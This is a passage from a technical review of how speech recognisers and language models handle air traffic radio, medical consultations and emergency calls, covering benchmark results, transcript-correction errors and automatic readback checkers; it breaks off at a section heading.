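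The software can also handle some misrecognized words. It looks first for callsigns that match completely, then for complete commands, incomplete commands and values on their own. Finally, it tries to form a partly matching callsign from the leftover words and ignores any it still can't use. If the transcript has "speed bird two alfa four" and the only aircraft in the area with a similar callsign is Speedbird 3 Alfa 4, the software selects that aircraft and lowers the result's plausibility rating.

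Software can extract an instruction from a garbled transcript and still miss an important part of it. In one of the 2021 examples, a controller told a pilot about the aircraft ahead and then gave a speed of "two fifty or below". The recogniser garbled most of the sentence, but the software still extracted a speed instruction of 250. The phrase "or below" was missing, so a speed limit became a fixed speed. Helmke and colleagues use the case to illustrate poor classification, because the software could not interpret seven of the words.

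When the software fails, a wrong command is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks like any other command. Early in the HAAWAII project, with six hours of local training data from one air traffic service, Helmke and colleagues extracted 72% of commands correctly and 10% wrongly. Adding callsigns from surveillance data raised the correct share to 86% and lowered the wrong share to 5%. Automatic readback checkers, which a later section covers, depend heavily on keeping the wrong share low.

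Converting words to concepts can lose information even when every word is right. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Control*, Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2025) translated more than 2,000 ground-control transmissions between a European and an American set of concepts. Passing through the European set lost 2.6% of command types, compared with 1.2% for the American set. One controller sent a Delta flight to the de-icing pad at runway 34R. The European set had no concept for de-icing, so the instruction became an order to taxi to runway 34R.

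### The Changi study

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, May 2026) tested language models on ground-control radio at Singapore's Changi Airport. The test used 1,000 utterances by controllers and pilots, about 1.2 hours of speech from March 2025. Each utterance had one of nine action types, such as HOLD, TAXI or CONTACT, and a set of critical slots.

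Five licensed tower controllers from Beijing rated how serious it would be to lose or misunderstand each kind of detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average ratings were 1.00 for callsigns, 0.95 for runways and conditions, 0.90 for taxiways, 0.30 for radio frequencies and 0.05 for greetings. Chang and colleagues used the ratings as weights in a risk score, on which higher is better:

Score = r × (weight of the correct critical slots) / (weight of all critical slots)

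The factor r is 1 if the model identifies the action type correctly. If it doesn't, r is 0 for high-risk actions such as HOLD, 0.4 for medium-risk ones such as CONTACT, and 0.8 for low-risk ones such as greetings. The study also reports a strict score, which is 1 if an utterance's action type and critical slots are all correct and 0 otherwise.

A CONTACT instruction tells a pilot to call another controller on a new frequency. Its critical slots are the callsign (1.00), the frequency (0.30) and the name of the controller's unit (0.25), which add up to 1.55.

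| What the software gets wrong | Risk score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1 |
| The controller's unit | 1.30 / 1.55 = 0.84 | 0 |
| The frequency | 1.25 / 1.55 = 0.81 | 0 |
| The action type | 0.4 × 1.55 / 1.55 = 0.40 | 0 |
| The callsign | 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.35 | 0 |

The ranking makes sense, since a wrong callsign sends the instruction to the wrong aircraft. But 0.81 is too high for an instruction that is meant only to give the pilot a frequency and gives the wrong one. The strict score is too low for a wrong unit name, because it is the same as for a wrong callsign.

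Chang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, transcripts from five speech recognisers and compared the results with those from clean human transcripts. The columns for action types and slots show F1 scores.

| Input to GPT-4o-mini | Action types | Slots | Risk score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transcripts | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Whisper large | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
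| Whisper medium | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Whisper turbo | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Whisper small | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| wav2vec2 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The model identified action types about as well from the output of each of the four Whisper versions as from clean text, but it lost most of the slots. Such a system might detect an instruction to hold but fail to identify which aircraft must hold or where. According to Chang and colleagues, no utterance came through any of the recognisers fully correct.

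### How far to trust the collapse

The study's results are probably worse than a well-built system's would be. None of its recognisers was trained on air traffic speech, although such training can greatly reduce errors, as the previous section explained. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for controllers, cites an experiment in which training on air traffic speech cut Whisper's WER on simulated controller speech from 16.7% to 1.2%. Chang and colleagues don't report a WER, so readers can't tell how bad their transcripts were or how much a better recogniser would have helped.

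GPT-4o-mini was also a weak choice for the second half of the cascade. Even with clean transcripts, its F1 score for telling controllers from pilots was 0.41, while random guessing would score about 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.95 on the same task, but Chang and colleagues didn't test it on a recogniser's output. They tested the models zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt.

The matching rule may itself have caused some of the failures. A slot counted as correct only if more than 90% of its tokens, roughly its words, overlapped with the reference, so a slot of ten tokens or fewer had to match completely. Whisper often writes numbers as digits, so a callsign ending in "321" could fail to match "three two one" even though Whisper had transcribed the number correctly. Chang and colleagues mention normalised slots in their reference annotations but describe no step that converts the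 recognisers' numbers to the same format.

The zeros suggest a problem of this kind. Some action types, such as STANDBY, need only a correct callsign, and even a poor recogniser should get a few of those right. Before any local training, the basic HAAWAII recogniser got 14% to 20% of controllers' words wrong and 27% to 32% of pilots'. The software that processed its output still extracted 23% to 41% of full commands correctly without surveillance data. That recogniser had at least been trained on other air traffic recordings, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes a true rate of zero hard to believe.

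Scoring rules can have effects of this size. In the Prague recordings, the measured rate of wrong commands rose from 2.0% to 12.7% when Helmke and colleagues included greetings and farewells. The software had recognised hundreds of them, but the annotators hadn't included any in the reference annotations, so each one counted as an error.

Many of the failures at Changi also had causes other than speech recognition. GPT-4o-mini got only 16% of utterances fully right from clean text, so recognition errors could make at most another 16% fail. GPT-5.1 had the best strict score on clean text, at 0.42. Gemini 3 Flash had the best risk score, 0.69, but a strict score of only 0.25. Several models extracted fewer than one in five runways correctly.

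The pattern survives these objections. Slots broke long before action types did, and context helps least in repairing them. We can infer little about other systems from the size of the collapse. Luvini and colleagues tested a full cascade on real traffic that also uses a language model but checks its output against surveillance data. It detected violations of procedure with an F1 score of 0.85 against human annotators who had not seen its results. Detecting violations is a different task from extracting every slot, but a system that lost nearly all its callsigns could not have done it.

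### A score that heavier errors can sink

In August 2026, the Singapore group published *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark with stricter scoring. It used 500 transcribed utterances from American and European traffic and no speech recogniser, so it tests only how language models handle correct words. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated the importance of each kind of detail.

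In the Changi risk score, correct minor details can make up for a serious error. The new score replaces the weighted average with a weighted geometric mean, in which a missed slot counts as 0.00001 instead of zero. If m is the missed share of the total slot weight, the score comes out at roughly

Score ≈ 0.00001^m

In one of the paper's examples, a model confuses Singapore Ground with Singapore Tower. An ordinary weighted average drops only to 0.92, but the new score drops to 0.39. In another example, a model mistakes flight level 240 for 250. The ordinary average is still 0.68, while the new score is 0.02.

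The paper presents the constant 0.00001 as a technical detail that prevents a logarithm of zero, and reports that changing it made no difference to the scores. But the formula suggests that changing it would affect the scores of instructions that a model gets partly right. With 0.001 instead, the confusion of Ground and Tower would score about 0.58. The harshness of the penalty is therefore a choice, and the best argument for it is that controllers tend to agree with it. When they rated 200 model outputs for acceptability, their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the new score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with plain F1.

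The benchmark also shows how much the zero-shot prompts may have lowered accuracy at Changi. GPT-4o-mini got every action and slot right in 26% of utterances with a zero-shot prompt, and in 51% when the prompt included air traffic rules and worked examples. Fine-tuning made a bigger difference. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 8% to 40% with ordinary training, and to 58% with training that put extra weight on critical slots. The best result was 61%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the fuller prompt. That is far better than at Changi, but it still means an error in about two out of every five instructions, even with perfect transcripts. Neither study tested a tuned recogniser together with a tuned or well-prompted model, which is the combination an air traffic service would buy.

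Conditions were among the hardest details to recover. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" differ by two words, but a pilot given the second instruction has to pass the waypoint RIVER before climbing. More than half of the utterances contained a condition. On average, four models recovered 19% of these conditions exactly with zero-shot prompts and 54% with the fuller prompt.

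Models that extract details equally well can also differ in how they judge danger. In a separate test, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* gave models 1,000 readbacks, most of them with deliberate errors, and asked how serious each error was. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same extraction scores, 0.338 and 0.343. But with zero-shot prompts, GPT-4o-mini underrated the danger in 46% of the readbacks and Qwen-Plus in only 5%. The fuller prompt brought GPT-4o-mini's rate down to 5% as well. The researchers wrote these readbacks to cover each type of error equally, so the percentages don't show how often a model would underrate danger on a live frequency.

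## What a language model does with a faulty transcript

A language model that receives only the transcript has no evidence of an error when a wrong sentence reads normally. If a sentence reads oddly, the model tends to turn it into something people usually say.

### Working from the words alone

A stronger language model doesn't recover words lost in transcription. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, converted 1,500 written questions to synthetic speech, added noise and passed Whisper's transcripts to four language models. Each model also received a correct written passage containing the answer. In one transcript, a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar became a question about the "first dynasty".

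In the worst noise, Whisper got half of the characters wrong, and each of the four language models kept only 63% to 71% of its score on the correct questions, even though the models differed a lot in ability. Much smaller errors also lowered scores. When exactly one character was wrong, the smallest model answered 53% of the questions exactly right, compared with 73% for the full set of correct questions. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but in Korean one character is a whole syllable and can change the meaning of a word.

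Jung and Choi also tried a simple remedy, adding a sentence to the prompt to warn that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors. This changed the scores of three models by less than one percentage point and lowered the fourth's by about 3.5 points. The warning was the same for every question, so it gave the models no information about which words to doubt.

Some of a speaker's doubt reaches the transcript in phrases like "I think" or "maybe", but a summary may leave these out. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal expressions of uncertainty became more common, but not enough to offset the loss. On an ambulance call, "I think he's breathing" could reach the dispatcher as "patient breathing". The benchmark *Possible or Definite?*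 (2026) tests whether the findings kept in clinicians' patient handover summaries retain their original degree of certainty.

A language model can recover from a transcription error when the conversation contains the same information elsewhere. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into transcripts of medical consultations and had language models write notes from them. The models recovered from 38.6% of the errors this way. Reversed negations and confusions between similar-sounding medical words were more likely to end up in the note when nothing else in the conversation contradicted them. A patient may describe a pain several times in a consultation, but a controller normally gives a flight level once, and the readback may be the only repetition.

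### The same consultation with and without noise

The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond WER*, a June 2026 test of AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the notes. The researchers took recordings of 272 acted consultations, about 52 hours of audio, and made noisy copies of each. Whisper large-v3 transcribed every version, and the language model Qwen3-235B turned the transcripts into structured notes with a triage level and safety flags. The researchers kept the model, prompt and settings fixed and minimized random variation so that differences between the notes would come from differences between the transcripts.

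They used either steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic or background speech. Each was 15, 10 or 5 decibels quieter than the consultation, so 5 decibels was the noisiest condition.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 list the clinical facts in human transcripts of the consultations, and physicians corrected the lists. GPT-5.2 then scored each note from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the list for that consultation. A score of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe and meant the note had at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk, such as a wrong number or a missing warning sign.

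| Added noise | Consultations with a negation error | Notes with a new false critical flag | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | – | 13.6% |
| Steady, 15 dB | 20.2% | 44.1% | 27.2% |
| Steady, 10 dB | 26.1% | 46.3% | 25.7% |
| Steady, 5 dB | 39.7% | 66.2% | 40.4% |
| Speech, 15 dB | 34.9% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Speech, 10 dB | 37.5% | 83.5% | 78.7% |
| Speech, 5 dB | 51.1% | 92.3% | 91.5% |

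The mildest steady noise raised the WER by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. One possible reason is that noise can introduce new errors while others disappear. WER shows only the net change, so the two transcripts may differ in many more words than the 0.71-point rise suggests.

The paper attributes the harm from steady noise largely to errors in small words that greatly affect meaning, such as "not". In one consultation, the patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the noisy transcript omitted "don't", so the note could record a rash the patient had denied. In another, intense pain for "the last two hours" became pain for "the last two days", which could make an emergency look less urgent. Both wrong sentences read naturally. At the mildest noise level, however, the share of consultations with a negation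 error rose by only about one percentage point, so lost negations probably explain few of the 37 additional unsafe notes. They may explain more at 5 decibels, where that share had doubled.

Background speech did far more damage because the recogniser picked up words from the other voices. One patient described an ache in the right ankle, and the transcript continued with a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. With the loudest background speech, the WER reached 54.7%. A clinician reading such a transcript would probably see that something was wrong. Errors from steady noise are much harder to notice. At all three levels of steady noise, more than 91% of the notes kept the triage level they had without added noise, so someone who saw only the triage level would have noticed little.

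The column for false critical flags looks worse than it should because it counts false flags that appear when noise is added but doesn't subtract those that disappear. Any instability in the model's output therefore raises the figure. The unsafe rate doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the judgement of GPT-5.2, which assigned the scores using reference facts that physicians had checked.

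The recordings without added noise were also a poor baseline, since Whisper already got about one word in six wrong. The experiment had no run with perfect transcripts, so it can't show how many of the first 37 unsafe notes were due to the recogniser and how many to the language model. Better recognition was possible, as *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) reports a WER of 6.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on 109 consultations from the same collection.

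Human raters have also found that AI scribes do worse with difficult audio. NEJM Clinician describes a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to The Hospitalist, the AI notes were worse overall than the clinicians' notes, and the gap was wider for visits with background noise or face masks. Five visits are too few to measure the size of that effect.

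### Requiring word-for-word evidence

The original prompt in the noise experiment told Qwen3 to quote the transcript to support safety-critical statements. The researchers' remedy enforces that rule in three steps. First, the model drafts the note and attaches a word-for-word quotation to each safety-relevant field. The same model then checks the draft against the transcript, and the only change it may make is to delete unsupported content. Finally, an ordinary program searches the transcript for each quotation, discards any that doesn't match exactly, and blanks every high-stakes field left without a quotation.

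They tested this only at the loudest noise level. The share of unsafe notes fell from 40.4% to 33.5% with steady noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech. The share of notes with new false critical flags also fell, from 66.2% to 51.8% with steady noise and from 92.3% to 83.8% with background speech.

The check catches statements that the language model made up, because they have no matching words in the transcript. It can't catch the recogniser's errors, because those are already in the transcript. "The last two days" is an exact quotation from the faulty transcript, and so is the sentence about the rash without its "don't". Blanking a field is also risky, because a reader might take an empty allergy field to mean that the patient has no allergies. The researchers accepted less complete notes in return for statements a person can trace. A later section discusses how to display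 such quotations to operators.

### Correcting the transcript

Developers can also ask a language model to repair the transcript before anything else uses it. Adedeji and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro correct the output of several speech recognisers on 191 simulated consultations from Nigeria, the UK and the US. The table gives the average WER before and after correction.

| Recogniser | Nigeria | UK | US |
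|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.2% → 8.5% |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B | 24.1% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.0% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

In all three countries, correction improved the transcripts from the weaker recognisers and worsened those from the best one. A good transcript has fewer errors to fix and more correct words that could be changed by mistake. Even where correction lowered the WER, it introduced some new errors. In the Nigerian consultations transcribed by Canary-1B, correction led to 44 fewer substituted medication names but 12 more inserted ones.

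Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separate the repairs from the damage:

Improvement in WER = (R − D + I) / N

R is the number of wrong words the corrector fixed, D the number of correct words it made wrong, I the net number of inserted words it removed, and N the number of words actually spoken. A corrector can introduce many errors and still reduce the total if it fixes more.

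An October 2026 paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on English medical dictation, Russian audiobooks and synthetic Russian speech about science. The model first transcribed each recording, then corrected its own draft without hearing the audio again. It introduced at least one error into 12.8% of the medical drafts that had been correct, and into 16.3% and 31.9% of the correct drafts in the two Russian sets. When the model heard the audio while correcting, these rates fell to between 1.0% and 2.6%. Yet text-only correction lowered the word error rate on the medical dictation by 0.88 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have concluded that it worked.

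In one medical recording, text-only correction changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another, a separate recogniser had written "oxyconosol" for "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and the corrector changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. This second change doesn't affect the formula's result, because one wrong word replaced another. But it makes the error much worse for a reader, who might have checked "oxyconosol" because it looks like a mistake, but has less reason to question the name of a real drug.

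Knowledge of common words can also help. Gemini corrected "forxa" to "forxiga", the drug the speaker had named, when it had no audio, but left the misspelling in place when it did.

The damage rates include harmless changes in spelling, and the medical and audiobook sets contained few transcripts that were correct to begin with. The prompts also differed depending on whether the model had the audio. This probably didn't cause the difference in damage, because the text-only prompt was stricter and included an instruction to leave anything doubtful unchanged. But the pattern may not hold for other models. Voxtral, a speech language model that rarely changed anything without audio, showed no consistent drop in damage when it had the audio. A third model, GPT Audio, made two of the three sets of transcripts worse even with the audio.

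Long invented passages should be easier to block than swapped words. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that GPT-4 made small edits when it improved a transcript, but often produced long passages unrelated to the original when it made one worse. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) proposes keeping the original transcript unless the correction passes two checks. Such checks could stop a long invented passage, but a change from "hair" to "hearing" might well pass because it is small and fluent.

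The language model can also ask the speaker. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), software marks doubtful parts of the transcript with the likely cause, such as noise or missing speech, and the language model uses the marks to ask a specific question before going further. Asking takes time on a busy frequency or an emergency call, but the speaker knows what was said.

### Reconstructing a broken emergency call

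*Efficient VoIP Communications through LLM-based Real-Time Speech Reconstruction and Call Prioritization* (Venkateshperumal, Rafi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system to help dispatchers when a bad connection, panic or illness breaks up a caller's speech. The system does more than correct words. It transcribes the call, finds similar calls in a database, and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to predict what the caller is most likely saying, which favours common emergencies over unusual ones.

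In one test, the transcript included the words "gun short" and "someone is having gun in school", and the model added the sentence "I heard gunshots" to its version of the call. The caller may well have said "gunshot", but the transcript doesn't establish that anyone heard shots, and police might respond differently to a report of shots than to a report of a gun. The paper presents the addition as valuable context, but because the sentence is in the first person, a dispatcher would read it as the caller's own words.

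The model also dropped details. A kidnapped caller's transcript ended with "i am drugged", but the reconstruction left out the drugging, which an ambulance crew would need to know about. It added that trees surrounded the caller, apparently based on the phrase "healthy trees".

The evaluation could not detect these problems. Venkateshperumal and colleagues treated low word overlap as desirable because they wanted the model to enrich the transcript, and they scored all 19 test calls at 100% for capturing the caller's meaning. For one of those calls, an incoherent message about a bicycle, the model answered that it couldn't determine the meaning. That was sensible, but the model gave no such warning about the gunshots or the trees, where the transcript contained enough for a plausible story.

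Words that the model invents can also affect a call's priority. A simple program is designed to search the reconstructed text for keywords, including "emergency", that trigger the highest severity level. The model described one caller with back pain as requesting an ambulance "for a medical emergency", although the word "emergency" wasn't in the transcript. The system also made the dangerous mistake of underrating severe calls, rating three of eight as moderate in one of the paper's two conflicting sets of results.

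GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably keep more of the details. But any model asked for the most likely message will produce one, and the dispatcher would still need the original transcript and the recording to tell which parts of it the caller said.

### Cascades and speech language models compared

A bad transcript from another program can mislead a cascade but not a speech language model. In one example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, a recogniser turned the command "heat down" into "feet down", and the cascade chose the wrong device and action.

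Jung and Choi found a consistent advantage for direct audio in their Korean test. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes audio directly, with a cascade in which Qwen2.5-7B reads a Whisper transcript. The two systems use nearly the same language model. On clean speech, Qwen2.5-Omni had an F1 score of 0.85 and the cascade 0.81. In the worst noise, the scores were 0.63 and 0.52.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports nearly the opposite result for noise. It compared four speech language models with Whisper-based cascades on synthetic English speech. When background babble was as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy across the tasks, while the speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them. At judging sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points better than the cascade in quiet conditions and 5.6 points worse in babble.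 The two studies used different languages, tasks, models and kinds of noise, so each result could be right for its own conditions. A control room with many people talking is closer to the babble condition in this study.

The same paper suggests that giving a language model audio directly may not remove recognition errors. The speech language model Ultravox and a cascade built on the same language model often failed in the same way. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Most of these errors came from the language model and occurred even though the transcript was correct. But in one question, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", losing the clue that the question was about Canada.

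Ultravox apparently makes something like a transcript internally. When the researcher removed the text-related information from its internal activity, its accuracy fell to almost zero. But this internal text is a poor substitute for a written transcript, since only about a third of the word fragments he decoded from the model's last layer appeared in the correct transcript.

Speech language models can also reason less well from speech than from text. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same questions in both forms. On a set of reasoning problems, it got 72.7% right from text and 59.9% from speech, while a cascade got 67.4%. Accuracy fell most on puzzles about who is telling the truth, from 89.6% to 52.0%. On a test of general knowledge, direct speech did better than the cascade, scoring 70.2% against 59.2%. Hsu and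 colleagues caution that the cascade also changed how the questions were presented, so transcription errors don't account for the whole difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether speech language models make use of pauses, tone and background sounds. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with audio than with text alone on questions where such cues could matter, although part of the gain came from how it formatted its answers. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, the three open speech language models mostly did worse than the strongest cascade at recognising emotion and sarcasm. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026 or uses real radio traffic or emergency calls.

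For now, the safer design seems to be to keep a separate transcript and also give the language model the audio. Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested this combination on medical dictation, with Whisper supplying the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash's corrections lowered the WER by 1.52 percentage points when it had the audio and raised it very slightly when it didn't. In one case, Gemini correctly changed Whisper's "see you soon" to "seizure". Because the system has both the separate transcript and the language model's version, it can show an operator or investigator where they differ. It can't flag a word that both programs get wrong in the same way, as Ultravox and the cascade did with "mountie".

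## Controllers and pilots: human errors and automatic readback checks

An automatic readback checker is worth having if it catches mistakes that controllers miss without interrupting them too often. Whether it does depends on the software and on how often pilots read instructions back incorrectly. When incorrect readbacks are rare, even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alerts.

### How often readbacks go wrong

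In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi analysed recordings of US air traffic radio for the FAA. According to Chen and colleagues, she found that pilots talking to control towers got at most 1% of readbacks wrong, and that controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. At those rates, up to four in every thousand readbacks are wrong and go uncorrected.

Prinzo and colleagues reported much higher figures for approach control in 2009, where controllers guide arriving and departing aircraft by radar. Pilots got 6% of readbacks wrong, and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. Chen and colleagues suspect a difference in method explains the gap. One likely difference is what each study counted as an error. A researcher who counts every omitted detail will find more errors, and controllers will have left most of the extra ones uncorrected because they didn't matter.

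Controllers accept many inexact readbacks. Chen and colleagues studied 150 dialogues between pilots and ground controllers at New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK) and found only three in which the controller demanded a correction. Controllers let pilots change the order of the items, leave out whether a taxi turn was left or right, or acknowledge a frequency change with "See ya". But if a pilot read back a wrong frequency, the controller corrected it.

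In one of the three dialogues, the controller told a pilot to cross runway "three one left", and the pilot read back "one three left". The controller repeated the instruction, and the pilot made the same mistake. The pilot got it right only when the controller said the runway's name twice in one transmission. The runway the pilot named by mistake, 13 left, also exists at JFK.

The share of readback errors that controllers catch seems to depend on where they work. In their 2021 paper on readback errors, Helmke and colleagues cite studies from the 1990s in which controllers caught 90% of wrong readbacks in en-route airspace, 63% at towers and 50% in approach control. Helmke and colleagues suggest that controllers miss more when transmissions follow each other more closely. The en-route figure is in some doubt, because Chen and colleagues describe Cardosi's en-route results as similar to her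 tower results.

Very few of these errors lead to an incident. Chen and colleagues estimate that uncorrected readback errors contributed to 129 US runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, over six years. Assuming one readback error per hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, they calculate one incursion for every 407,000 readback errors. The calculation requires every tower to be open around the clock. Many close at night, so the real number of errors is probably lower and the risk from each one higher, though still tiny.

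Miscommunication is widely said to account for about 80% of aviation incidents and accidents. Helmke and colleagues (2021) trace this figure to reports in a NASA database, but say only that miscommunication was at least one of the circumstances in roughly 80% of the cases. For Europe, they cite miscommunication as the reason for about 30% of incidents. Neither percentage conflicts with the tiny risk per error, since most errors can be harmless even if many incidents involve one.

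### Long messages, expectations and accents

Several studies cited by Helmke and colleagues link long transmissions and complex instructions to readback errors or requests to repeat. These problems are also more common among non-native speakers of English, and among pilots on approach than among those departing. Deviations from standard phraseology raise the rate too. In one survey, 85% of controllers said they followed the standard phraseology, but fewer than 20% of their transmissions followed it in detail.

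Pilots may also hear what they expect to hear. In an example dialogue from the 2021 paper, a Lufthansa pilot asks for flight level 380. The controller clears the aircraft to 370, and the pilot reads back 380. The controller notices and repeats the instruction.

In another example, a pilot asks to fly directly to a point called AKI. The controller clears the aircraft to AKC, and the pilot reads back AKI. The controller then replies "roger alfa kilo india". Someone listening to the frequency couldn't tell whether the controller had decided to grant the original request or had now misheard too. Helmke and colleagues want a checker to keep its warning on in such a case.

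Many of these errors involve numbers. More than a third of en-route readback errors in Cardosi's recordings concerned radio frequencies. These are less worrying than altitude errors, because a pilot who calls on the wrong frequency usually finds out. In a European study of incidents, almost 40% of miscommunications led to an aircraft leaving its assigned altitude. About 10% of communication errors in another study involved confusing a speed with a heading. Both are usually three-digit numbers, so "two one zero" could be either if the pilot misses the word before it.

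### The wrong aircraft answers

Similar callsigns on the same frequency play a part in about 20% of communication errors, according to studies cited by Helmke and colleagues. In 0.2% to 0.8% of cases, a pilot answered a transmission meant for another aircraft. In one study, the people involved noticed only 39% of these mix-ups.

A readback from the wrong pilot is hard to catch by comparing numbers. If that pilot reads back "descend flight level one hundred" correctly, the instruction and the readback agree. The only clue is the callsign, which pilots often shorten or leave out. In Cardosi's en-route recordings, about a quarter of all readbacks had a missing or incomplete callsign. Among incorrect readbacks, the share was 42%.

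Software has the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that when a pilot spoke immediately after an instruction, it was the right pilot more than 99% of the time. A checker that can't recognize the callsign could therefore pair the two transmissions by timing alone. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the wrong pilot answers, such a checker would attribute the readback to the aircraft the controller addressed and report no error.

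### An altitude misheard near Kuala Lumpur

In February 1989, a Flying Tiger Line Boeing 747 cargo plane was approaching Kuala Lumpur. The controller cleared it down to 2,400 feet with the words "descend two four zero zero". The captain took this as "descend to four zero zero" and answered "okay, four zero zero". The controller didn't correct him. The crew descended towards 400 feet, and the plane struck a hillside, killing all four people on board.

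The captain's answer exposed the mistake because it was one digit short. But it also left out the unit and the word "descend", so the controller had few cues to notice the error. Had the controller used the standard form, "two thousand four hundred feet", the captain could hardly have mistaken "two" for "to".

A speech recogniser could also make the captain's mistake. "Two" and "to" sound the same, and "descend to" is a common phrase. If the recogniser wrote "descend to four zero zero", a checker would compare 400 with 400 and raise no alert. Software that compares the cleared altitude with terrain height would be more likely to catch the error, because the terrain data doesn't depend on what anyone heard.

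### From two transmissions to an alert

The most thoroughly tested readback checker comes from HAAWAII, the European project whose recognisers are described in an earlier section. It relies mainly on hand-written rules, with a small trained text classifier as a second check, and doesn't use a large language model.

The software first transcribes the controller's and pilot's transmissions and converts each into concepts, namely the callsign, command type, value and any conditions. When the controller gives an instruction that requires a readback, the software records that one is due from that aircraft's pilot. If the pilot's next transmission contains the same concepts, the software marks the readback as correct. If the concepts differ, it records an error, and if no complete readback arrives within a set time, such as 30 seconds, it marks the readback as missing.

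An automatic check has to accept harmless differences between the instruction and the readback. It should accept "speed" in reply to an instruction to "reduce", but flag "right" in reply to an instruction to turn left. Pilots at the three air traffic services that Helmke and colleagues studied in 2021 left out units such as "flight level" in 26% to 42% of transmissions. Leaving them out is poor practice, but flagging every omission would produce more alerts than controllers could tolerate.

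A pilot may reply to the controller with a request instead of a readback, such as "say again" or a question about how to spell a waypoint. The final version of the checker therefore also tracks requests and corrections.

Helmke and colleagues suggest showing a yellow light as soon as the software finds a mismatch. The light would turn red only if the controller hadn't reacted after some seconds, and a correction would cancel the alert. The retired controllers whom Chen and colleagues consulted also liked the idea of a delay, since it spares controllers from alerts about errors they are already correcting.

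### The Icelandic results

In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues tested the checker on radio traffic from Isavia, Iceland's air traffic service. The recordings, made in the summer of 2020, contain 7.7 hours of speech in en-route airspace. The researchers grouped them into 2,200 exchanges, of which 87, or 4%, contained a readback error under the official rules. About half of these errors were missing readbacks.

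They ran the checker several times, replacing parts of it with human work to see where the mistakes came from.

| What the checker worked from | Errors caught, of 87 | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts checked by people | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Human transcripts, automatic extraction of concepts | 82 | 113 | 58% |
| Speech recogniser, rules only | 72 | 163 | 69% |
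| Speech recogniser, rules and classifier | 71 | 145 | 67% |

The full system caught 82% of the errors. That figure may be too high, because the researchers used software to pick out possible errors before people classified them, and any error the software missed might never have been counted.

Helmke and colleagues compare the 82% with the 50% to 63% that controllers catch in approach control and at towers. But the Icelandic recordings come from en-route airspace, where, according to their source, controllers catch 90%. In a 2024 study by Pilmannová and colleagues, which Chung cites, people judged readbacks with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system with 59.9%. A checker that performs worse than the controller can still be useful if it catches errors the controller misses, but none of these studies measured that.

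The project also ran trials in May 2022 with six Isavia controllers, who played both controller and pilot and made many of the errors on purpose. Of 76 readbacks, 51 were wrong. The checker caught 42 of these and raised 6 false alerts. By these counts, it detected 82% of the errors and 12.5% of its alerts were false, but the paper's summary reports 80% detection and 11% false alarms. The summary also reports word error rates (WER) of 5% for controllers and 10% for pilots.

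### Why most alerts are false

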